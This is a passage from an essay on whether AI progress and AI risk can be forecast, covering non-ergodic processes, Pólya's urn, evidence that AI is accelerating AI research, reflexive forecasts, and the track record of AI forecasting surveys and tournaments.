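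Yet Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a probability judgement about the same unprecedented event. Aryeh Englander, another reader, pointed out that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. He accepted their preference for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies would also be good enough if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently demand that people who propose restrictions justify them, but they can't treat the lack of a justified high estimate as evidence that the risk is low.

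### How much of this applies to dates and capabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor exempt forecasts of AI milestones from most of their argument. Milestones happen often enough for forecasters to build relevant track records, and the probabilities aren't tiny, so the problem of F and G hardly arises. Bias also shows up quickly. Todd could tell within 18 months that most forecasts had underestimated AI progress, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 that soon.

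Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters define milestones too narrowly. Metaculus users once gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. METR's time horizons are a better guide to what AI can do in a job, though they still favour tasks that a computer can mark.

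Forecasts of transformative AI fall somewhere in between, because forecasters have little evidence about how much capability it takes to transform an economy. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society disagree mainly about history and how technology changes, which technical expertise won't settle. If they are right, a forecast that AI will transform the economy by 2040 shares some of the weakness of an extinction forecast, even if the forecast of the underlying capability is sound.

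How much justification a forecast needs depends on what a government does with it. A minister who funds a retraining programme because AGI might arrive by 2035 is spending public money on an uncertain project, as ministers often do. If she used the same forecast to ban large training runs, the affected companies could fairly ask for evidence that supports the forecast and evidence that the ban would make anyone safer.

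## Whether a non-ergodic process can still be forecast

The companies could also ask why anyone expects today's AI trends to continue. Paul Davidson would answer that nobody has grounds to expect this, because the economy is non-ergodic, which means its one history may not represent all possible histories. But some non-ergodic processes are easy to forecast, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't support his conclusion.

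### Pólya's urn

Pólya's urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back and add another of the same colour. The share of red in each urn settles at its own level, and every level is equally likely. If a thousand people each owned such an urn, about a hundred would end up with less than 10 percent red and about a hundred with more than 90 percent. The average over all the urns is 50 percent, but no owner could discover that by watching only her own urn.

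She doesn't need to. After *r* reds in *n* draws her urn holds *r* + 1 red balls out of *n* + 2, so the chance that the next ball is red is exactly:

(*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

If 80 of her first 100 draws were red, the chance that her next draw is red is 81/102, or 79 percent. She can work this out without looking into the urn. The average over everybody's urns would be a much worse forecast, because she will draw from her own.

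She can also work out how reliable 79 percent is as a long-run forecast. Her urn will typically settle within about 4 percentage points of it. If she had made only five draws, four of them red, her forecast would be 71 percent, with a typical error of about 16 points.

### Why the order of the draws doesn't matter

The formula is the same as Laplace's rule for the sunrise. This is surprising, because Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but never changes, whereas the contents of Pólya's urn change with every draw. Bruno de Finetti explained the match in the 1930s. Consider the three ways to draw two reds and a blue:

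- Red, red, blue: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- Red, blue, red: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
- Blue, red, red: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if, as here, reordering the results never changes their probability. De Finetti proved that any endless exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no results has the same probabilities as the results of picking a coin at random from a collection with different biases and tossing it forever. For Pólya's urn, every bias from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, as Laplace assumed for the probability of sunrise.

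Suppose one person draws from Pólya's urn behind a closed door, and another picks a coin from this collection and tosses it repeatedly behind a second door. Someone who hears only the results can never work out which door is which. The best forecasts are therefore the same for both, even though each draw from the urn affects all later draws and the coin tosses don't affect each other. So the positive feedback that makes the urn non-ergodic doesn't prevent forecasting.

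Bayesians like de Finetti's theorem because it lets them do without objective chances. A forecaster who thinks only that the order of the results is irrelevant will have the same credences as someone who believes the results come from a coin of unknown bias. She still has to defend her judgement about the order. If she applied it to the level of AI ability in each year, she would be treating the 1966 and 2026 levels as interchangeable. The judgement is more plausible for year-to-year improvements.

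### Stable steps

A random walk with drift changes each year by a random amount whose average is constant. Its level never settles, so it is non-stationary and therefore non-ergodic. But every step comes from the same distribution, so past steps are a fair sample of future ones.

Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles twice a year on average, typically with one doubling more or less than that in any given year. A forecaster who has seven years of data and looks *h* years ahead will have a typical error, in doublings, of:

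√(*h* + *h*²/7)

The *h* term comes from luck in future years, and the *h*²/7 term comes from estimating the average from only seven past years. Her typical error is about 1.1 doublings one year ahead and 4.9 doublings ten years ahead. Since she expects 20 doublings in ten years, a given level of ability might easily arrive two and a half years earlier or later than she forecasts. A forecast with that wide a margin is still useful to a government.

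In *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, Álvarez and Ehnts (2016) disagree with the post-Keynesians who have cited the fact that most economic series are non-stationary as evidence for Davidson's view. The random walk supports their position, at least on forecasting, because a series with a rising level can still be forecast as long as its steps are stable.

Trends in AI capabilities haven't been entirely stable. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dated the change to April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent around October 2024. Two separate trends best described three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The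 fourth measure showed no acceleration.

A modeller can allow for this by letting the average step jump from time to time. If it jumped once in the seven years from 2019 to 2025, Laplace's rule gives a 2 in 9 chance (22 percent) of a jump next year. But one jump gives almost no information about the size or direction of the next.

*Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty*, an essay by a co-author of the economist Roman Frydman, objects to models of this kind. Even those that let the economy switch between regimes assume that future switches will resemble earlier ones, so the future is still "a probabilistic replica of the past". The essay gives AI as an example of an innovation whose effects nobody can objectively know in advance, even as probabilities. It accepts statistical predictions, but only as guesses. It also denies that everything is always changing, since economists would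 then find no stable patterns. This suggests that the steps in AI trends may be predictable for years at a time, while the probability of a jump remains a matter of judgement.

### O'Donnell and Davidson

Rod O'Donnell, an economist who shares much of Davidson's outlook, thinks post-Keynesians should give up ergodicity altogether. Ergodicity is defined in terms of averages over infinitely long series, but people only have finite ones, so nobody can find out whether the economy is ergodic. O'Donnell calls this problem "pre-infinity indeterminacy" in *Third contribution to the ergodic/nonergodic critique* (2016). He thinks Davidson assumes that the world is non-ergodic when he should demonstrate it.

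Pólya's urn supports O'Donnell, because even an infinite record might not show whether a process is ergodic. If a Pólya urn settles at 80 percent red, its record looks just like that of an urn with 80 red balls and 20 blue ones whose contents never change. Only the unchanging urn is ergodic. But after a long record, a forecaster would put the chance of red on the next draw at about 80 percent for either urn, and she can make that forecast without knowing which urn she has.

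O'Donnell attributes uncertainty to the limits of human abilities and knowledge. In his reading, Keynes abandoned the assumption of perfect knowledge for reasons unrelated to ergodicity. In *Second contribution to the ENE critique*, O'Donnell (2016) blames much of the confusion on how Davidson frames the choice between an ergodic and a non-ergodic world.

Olesen (2016), in *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?*, describes Davidson's reply to O'Donnell. Davidson argued that if O'Donnell were right about all theories, astronomers couldn't know whether they could predict the next solar eclipse, yet they predict eclipses to the minute. O'Donnell answered that he had meant only economic theories. The example doesn't help Davidson much anyway, because astronomers rely on laws of motion that they understand and have good reason to think constant, and they never had to show that eclipses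 are ergodic.

Davidson also argued that O'Donnell's view helps free-market economists, because if nobody can know how the economy works, there is no reason to expect government regulation to improve it. This criticism is unfair to O'Donnell, since people with limited knowledge can still know that some policies work better than others.

Álvarez and Ehnts go further than O'Donnell and argue that only mathematical systems can be ergodic or non-ergodic, so the terms don't apply to a real economy. They add that an ergodic system can be unpredictable. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between two starting points grow exponentially until the paths have nothing in common, even though the long-run averages may be regular. A forecaster can therefore do better with a non-ergodic process than with an ergodic one.

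Olesen concludes that O'Donnell may well be right about the mathematics, but that Davidson's main point still holds because the economy doesn't repeat itself. He suspects that the dispute might never have started if Davidson had written about "non-repetitiveness" instead.

The disagreement between Davidson and O'Donnell affects whether research can improve AI forecasts. If Davidson is right that the odds of some events don't exist yet, research can't uncover them. If O'Donnell is right that uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, some people may be much less uncertain than others, and research might help the rest, up to a point. For example, a researcher at an AI company who has seen unreleased models can presumably forecast next year's models better than a member of the public can.

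### What has to stay fixed

The owner of Pólya's urn can forecast its draws because she knows the rule for adding balls and the rule never changes. Suppose that after 100 draws, 80 of them red, somebody secretly changes the rule so that each ball drawn goes back with ten balls of the opposite colour. The chance of red on the next draw is still 79 percent, because the urn's contents are the same as before. Twenty draws later, the chance will average about 53 percent, compared with 79 percent under the old rule.

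Her record contains no trace of the new rule, and a longer record would not have helped. This is the strongest version of Davidson's argument, but it does not depend on the process being non-ergodic. She would be just as surprised if somebody changed the mix of 80 red and 20 blue balls in the ergodic urn.

But if she learns the new rule, she can forecast the urn as well as before. If she only suspects a change, she can compare the next few dozen draws with what the old rule predicts. A forecaster of AI progress likewise has to ask whether the way that progress comes about has changed, and whether she can measure the change.

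### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

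A larger share of the work doesn't have to mean faster progress. METR studied the pace itself, with staff spending eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period already includes the acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024, so this would be a second jump about eighteen months after the first.

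The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

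Estimating how much of the acceleration AI caused is even harder, though METR tentatively put it at about 80 percent. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

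Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks 80 percent is too high. Companies also use computing power to run experiments, and a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a reason to buy more of it. He uses a model in which progress in software depends on research labour *L*, human or AI, and on the compute *C* for experiments:

progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

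If research labour and experimental compute both double, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would raise progress by only 46 percent, because researchers would have to wait for their experiments. Tadepalli counts this compute separately and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This correction also matters for forecasting, because there are long records of growth in compute but less than a year's experience of AI systems leading a substantial part of the research.

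Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reached a different conclusion about the company's own work, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated some parts of the work, but humans were still involved.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that he said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains and in its release of four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. The two statements may be compatible. A company can release models more often without improving them faster, and the report may not have covered the latest work. But a forecaster who relied on only one of them would be misled.

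There is fairly good evidence that the process is changing at Anthropic, but the evidence for the industry as a whole is mixed. METR and Anthropic did not fully agree even about the models that existed in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

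Progress at Anthropic over the next three years depends heavily on whether the recent doubling of its pace is temporary, lasting, or the first of several. If the pace falls back to its old level, three years will bring three years' worth of progress by the old standard. If it stays at twice that level, they will bring six. If it keeps doubling every year, from 2 to 4 to 8 times the old level, they will bring fourteen. A forecaster can't tell from a single year at double speed which of these to expect. She can still give each a probability, but she will have to base it mostly on her view of how AI research works and only a little on the trend.

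### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Predicting the next draw from an urn doesn't affect the draw, but a forecast about AI may affect what it predicts, because the people who decide how much to spend on AI and how to regulate it read forecasts. Economists call this effect reflexivity.

People's choices can make a trend more predictable if enough of them want it to continue. The semiconductor industry is the best-known case. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip companies came to treat Moore's law as a target. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps showing what each new generation of chips would require, and companies planned their research around them, knowing that their suppliers and rivals were doing the same. This helped make the prediction come true.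 Moore's law therefore supports Davidson's claim that people create the economic future, but it is also one of the most successful long-range technology forecasts.

Expectations about AI have begun to have a similar effect. In The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, Google DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, describes the industry's investment as a bet on AI that makes better AI. He admits that today's revenue can't justify the spending and warns of a possible "air pocket". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a company founded to pursue self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors who believe that such AI is close bring it closer by funding it, but if they lose faith, progress may slow for lack of money, which will make their doubts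 seem justified.

A forecast can also prove wrong because people act on it. A warning of catastrophe, for example, may frighten a government into preventing it. Anthropic says it expects its own measurements would change if AI companies agreed to slow down together, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged.

It might seem that no public forecast of AI risk could then be correct, since people would react to any number and make it wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that this doesn't follow. Suppose a government takes more precautions the higher the published risk of some AI disaster, so that:

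true risk = 0.30 − 0.20 × published risk

A forecaster who publishes 30 percent will be wrong, because the government's reaction brings the risk down to 24 percent. If she then publishes 24 percent, the government relaxes a little and the risk rises to 25.2 percent. To publish a forecast *p* that stays accurate after the government reacts, she can solve *p* = 0.30 − 0.20*p*, which gives *p* = 0.25.

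When there is only one number to forecast, their general argument can be shown on a graph, with the published probability along the bottom and the true probability that results from publishing it up the side. A forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal line on which the two are equal. The curve starts at or above the diagonal on the left, since no probability is below 0, and ends at or below it on the right, since none is above 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one correct forecast exists.

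A forecaster can be left with no correct figure to publish if the response to her forecast changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the government bans large training runs if the published risk is 20 percent or more, and does nothing otherwise. The true risk is 5 percent with the ban and 30 percent without it. Any figure below 20 percent is then too low because no ban follows, and any figure of 20 percent or more is too high because it triggers the ban. She can avoid the problem by publishing the risk both with and without a ban and leaving the decision to the government.

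Such a jump is less likely if nobody knows exactly where the government's threshold lies. If the chance of a ban rises steadily from zero at a published risk of 15 percent to 100 percent at a published risk of 25 percent, the curve is continuous. The forecaster can then correctly publish about 19.3 percent, which leads to a 43 percent chance of a ban.

Investors create the opposite problem, because their reaction to a forecast helps make it come true, and several forecasts may be correct. Suppose a higher published chance of AGI by 2035 attracts more investment, which raises the true chance. The true chance is 10 percent if the published chance is 20 percent or less, 70 percent if it is 60 percent or more, and rises linearly in between. Forecasts of 10, 40 and 70 percent are then all correct, but 40 is unstable. If a forecaster keeps updating the published figure to match the true chance,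 it climbs to 70 from a start of 42 and falls to 10 from a start of 38.

In that situation the forecaster can't use accuracy to decide which forecast to publish, and her choice partly determines what happens. A scoring rule doesn't solve the problem either. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if she publishes 10 percent and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if she publishes 70 percent. If she cared only about her score, she would publish 10 percent even if publishing 70 percent led to a better outcome.

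Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could predict the event if she kept her forecast to herself, and that she knew how people would react to a public one. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. No government has faced a credible official forecast of a 25 percent risk of an AI disaster, so nobody has data on how one would react. George Shackle would call the government's reaction a crucial decision that it hasn't made yet. Their proof removes one reason for thinking that public forecasts of AI are bound to fail, but it gives forecasters no way to find the correct number.

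### Observations that would settle whether AI trends are stable

No finite record can prove that a trend will last, but forecasters can check whether AI progress has stayed regular while AI systems took over more of the research. Of all changes, that shift is the most likely to disrupt the trend.

A forecaster can watch for changes in the pace of progress, but a small change may take years to detect. In the random walk with two doublings a year and a typical variation of one, an increase to four doublings a year would stand out from luck by two standard errors after one year. A 40 percent increase, to 2.8 doublings, would take about six years to stand out as clearly. Testing models more often wouldn't help, because the effect of luck on the average shrinks only as the record gets longer. Records from several developers would help only to the extent that the developers' luck is independent.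 METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic should therefore be fairly easy to confirm or refute by the end of 2027, while the 1.4 for all developers could remain in dispute into the 2030s.

Forecasters can learn more from how the pace of progress changes with AI's share of the research than from the pace alone. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise their longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. If Claude's share at Anthropic rose from 26 to 50 percent and progress didn't speed up, the old trend would look robust. If the pace rose with the share in a regular way, forecasters could fit a new rule to the two series and forecast with it. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to measure this automation in a standard form, because outsiders who infer it from indirect signs will do much worse. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators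 check its figures, but a comparison with Google would need the same measurements from both companies.

Companies could also separate AI's contribution from that of computing power by giving some teams better AI systems while keeping their compute for experiments constant. The results would help decide between METR's estimate of 80 percent and Tadepalli's of less than half. Forecasters could then work out how much the trend would slow if chips became scarce.

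Researchers could test for reflexivity by asking AI companies and investors to record their spending plans before and after a prominent forecast appears. If the plans hardly change, the forecast can be treated much like a forecast of draws from an urn.

The observation most damaging to the case for forecasting would be another jump like those of 2024 and 2025 that no measured input (compute, money or AI's share of the work) explains. Forecasters could account for one such surprise by widening their ranges. If jumps kept coming and each had a different cause, Davidson would be right about AI trends in practice, whether or not the process is formally non-ergodic.

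## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Between 2021 and 2026, hundreds of people made forecasts about AI that can now be checked. Most concern test scores, company revenue and similar quantities one to five years ahead. Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI itself, so these forecasts matter to the dispute mainly if skill at forecasting a few years ahead carries over to forecasting transformative AI.

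### The 2022 tournament three years on

In 2022, the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance of extinction and also answered questions with much earlier deadlines. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including questions on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the participants' answers with the outcomes.

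Three of the AI questions asked about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. A fourth asked when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

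| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One such surprise could be bad luck. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. The outcomes were related, because better language models helped with all of them, but the chance of all four still can't exceed the superforecasters' smallest figure, 2.3 percent. The experts' figures allow a chance of up to 8.6 percent, so the outcome is weaker evidence against their forecasts.

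Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across the resolved questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

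Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

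The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero. Three years of results therefore gave no reason to trust the worried participants more than the sceptical ones, or vice versa.

In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) reported that progress on the MATH benchmark was much faster than predicted in forecasts he had commissioned in 2021. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. However, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared events with a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their overall answers "just right". These conclusions can all be correct, because early and late surprises can cancel out across 32 varied tasks,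 whereas questions about language models all depend on the same technology.

### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 what would happen by the end of that year. They were mostly readers of the site, and many were junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were much more bullish than the tournament's participants. Epoch AI published the results:

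| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
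| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because two errors nearly cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, with a reported score of about 25 percent on the test. The median forecast was around 30 percent below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and around 10 percent too high among those who answered after it. Epoch AI's reviewer also overreacted to o3, writing in May 2025 that he expected scores well above 50 percent.

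The Cybench forecast was the least accurate among the benchmarks, at 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents who explained their forecasts had stressed how hard the test was but did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models could help hackers.

Respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects outside the benchmarks. They put the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent each time, though three questions are too few to prove much. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with biological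 weapons.

The survey respondents' revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the three companies were taking in about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. But the forecast would have been too low even with the correct starting figure. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which from $6.4 billion would have given at most $19 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

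Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained it, which is close to good calibration. For revenue, only 58 percent did. Each percentage is based on more than a hundred people, but they were all forecasting the same few outcomes, so the results are much weaker evidence of calibration than forecasts on a hundred separate questions would be.

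Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. One reason may be that people who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about what they mean. This is the main disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away.

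### Forecasts for 2026

Todd compared different groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. He estimated that what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

Many of his comparisons come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which he joined in August 2025. He expected faster progress than most of its members did, and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI scored 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

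The panel's forecasts of time horizons became outdated even sooner. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. According to Todd, AI reached 3 hours that month, though METR didn't publish the measurement until May.

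Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He hadn't known whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he had forecast a rate between the old one and the new one. He had also thought about scores in percentage points, which is misleading for a test that AI has barely begun to solve. On FrontierMath, for example, the odds of solving a problem rose from 2:98 in late 2024 to 40:60 a year later, a 33-fold increase. Another 33-fold increase would bring the score to 96 percent by the end of 2026, while adding another 38 points would bring it to only 78 percent. The odds scale would have worked much better here, but it is easier to choose the right scale once the result is known.

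The biggest misses were in mathematics. Todd quotes a December 2024 survey of AI researchers whose median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's paper on its standing panel, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, less than a year after that paper appeared, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, with a computer-checked proof.

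A median of 2054 is compatible with some chance of 2026, so an early arrival doesn't prove that these forecasts were unreasonable. Todd's own forecast is easier to judge. He had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7 percent, which gives a Brier score of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible score. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

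Not all forecasts were too slow. Most forecasters had expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as wrong. Those four included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one marked correct was that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad, to which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

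The two records differ largely because the site tracks bold claims, while Todd mostly scored panels. Even the boldest forecasters with a detailed model have now erred in both directions, expecting progress to be faster than it was on some measures and slower on others. By the summer of 2026, events had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate for Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount that the scenario had placed five months later.

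### An essay from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He guessed what the next year would bring, then built each later year's forecast on the one before. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

He predicted that in 2023 companies would spend more than $100 million to train a model and earn enough to cover the cost. He foresaw American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He wrote that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer in "bureaucracies", groups of cooperating models that people now call agents. He also expected AI assistants to arrive properly in 2026 without raising economic growth.

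Kokotajlo got other parts of the story wrong. He expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split political groups into separate versions of the internet. He thought new chip factories would open faster and ease the chip shortage, but the shortage got worse. He also expected developers to build agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used programming, mathematics and web research tasks.

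Kokotajlo's essay is a partial counterexample to Popper's argument that nobody can predict the content of future discoveries. Kokotajlo described "notes to self", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. He reached the idea by asking what the obvious next step would be after models that predict text. But he could not have known how developers would train agents, and he says he was lucky with the exact years.

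Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" is weaker evidence than a scored forecast. He attached no probabilities to most of the story, so nobody can calculate how surprised he should have been by what happened, and he is one of the people judging its accuracy. People also have a reason to reread a 2021 essay that did well and forget the others.

### Dates that move between surveys

We can't yet check AI researchers' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, but repeated surveys show how stable those forecasts are. The pooled answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved one year earlier in six years and then 13 years earlier in one, a comparison by the organisers that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*.

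Part of the shift may come from who answered. According to AI Impacts, which runs the survey, about 700 researchers from two conferences answered in 2022, and 2,778 from six conferences and journals answered in 2023. The questions were mostly the same, so changes in wording explain little. The organisers also have to choose which kind of curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Those choices probably affect the date in any one survey more than they affect the shift between two surveys analysed in the same way.

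The fourteen months between the surveys also included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a coherent forecaster may change her mind a lot after surprising evidence. There is a limit to how much she should expect to, however. If her credence in an event starts at *p*, the squares of all her later changes, up to the day the question is settled, add up on average to:

*p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a researcher's credence in high-level machine intelligence by 2047 rose from 38 to 50 percent between the two surveys. For a rational forecaster who starts at 38 percent, the squared changes in credence should add up, on average, to no more than 0.38 × 0.62, or 0.236. This change contributes 0.12², or 0.014, about a sixteenth of that limit, so one 13-year shift is no sign of irrationality. But anyone who in 2022 relied on the 2060 date to be right within a decade would have found that, a year later, similar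 experts gave a date more than a decade earlier.

The direction of the changes is more worrying. A coherent forecaster can't expect to revise her credence in a known direction, because if she knew that next year's evidence would make AGI seem nearer, she should already think it nearer. Sarma and colleagues describe a consistent movement toward earlier dates, but the first two surveys on their list don't quite fit. In the first, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median respondent gave even odds of machines that could do most professions by 2040 to 2050. The next survey gave a later date, 2061, but it asked about machines that could do every task. Every change since 2016 has been toward earlier dates, including in the 2024 survey, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. If the next surveys also move earlier, researchers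 are probably updating too slowly.

The gap between answers to related questions is much larger than any of these shifts. In the 2023 survey, the pooled date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. The organisers randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so neither new evidence nor a different mix of people is likely to explain the gap. This difference therefore casts more doubt on the survey dates than the 13-year shift does.

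### AI systems as forecasters

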